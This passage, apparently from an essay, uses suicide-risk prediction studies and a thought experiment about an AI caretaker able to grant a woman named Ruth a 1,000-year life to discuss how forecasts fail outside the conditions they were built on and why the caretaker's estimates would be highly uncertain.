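A forecast that works in one place can go wrong even in a fairly similar one. The model that Lagerberg and colleagues tested in Oxford came from Sweden, where about 1 percent of people died by suicide in the year after self-harm. It ranked the Oxford patients by risk reasonably well, with a C index of 0.73, but predicted about 75 percent more deaths than occurred. The researchers corrected it using the Oxford patients' outcomes. Nobody could make the same correction for people who live for 1,000 years, because nobody has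 lived that long.

Suppose the caretaker can offer Ruth a life that long and wants to know how likely she is to have another wish to die that lasts at least a year. Two invented theories fit the same four decades of data:

- The chance is 2 percent in every decade: 8 percent after 40 years, and 87 percent after 1,000 years.
- The chance is 2 percent a decade for 40 years, and nobody develops such a wish after that: 8 percent after 40 years, and 8 percent after 1,000 years.

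Living far longer than anyone has so far might make people wiser and more contented, or it might give them time to tire of everything they enjoy. A study of ordinary lives can't show which, however many people it includes. An AI might understand human psychology well enough to have a view worth hearing, but that view would be a theory about a situation nobody has been in. The caretaker should therefore give it to Ruth with far less confidence than a forecast for the next two years.

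The data also come from people who still had other ways to die. Survivors left hospital, people who turned away from a bridge could go somewhere else, and patients whose doctors refused them could ask another doctor. Some seriously ill people find life easier to bear once they know they can end it, so removing that option might make a wish to die last longer. It might also shorten the wish, if people stopped thinking about an option they no longer had. None of these studies followed people who knew they could never die unless a caretaker agreed, so neither possibility has been tested.
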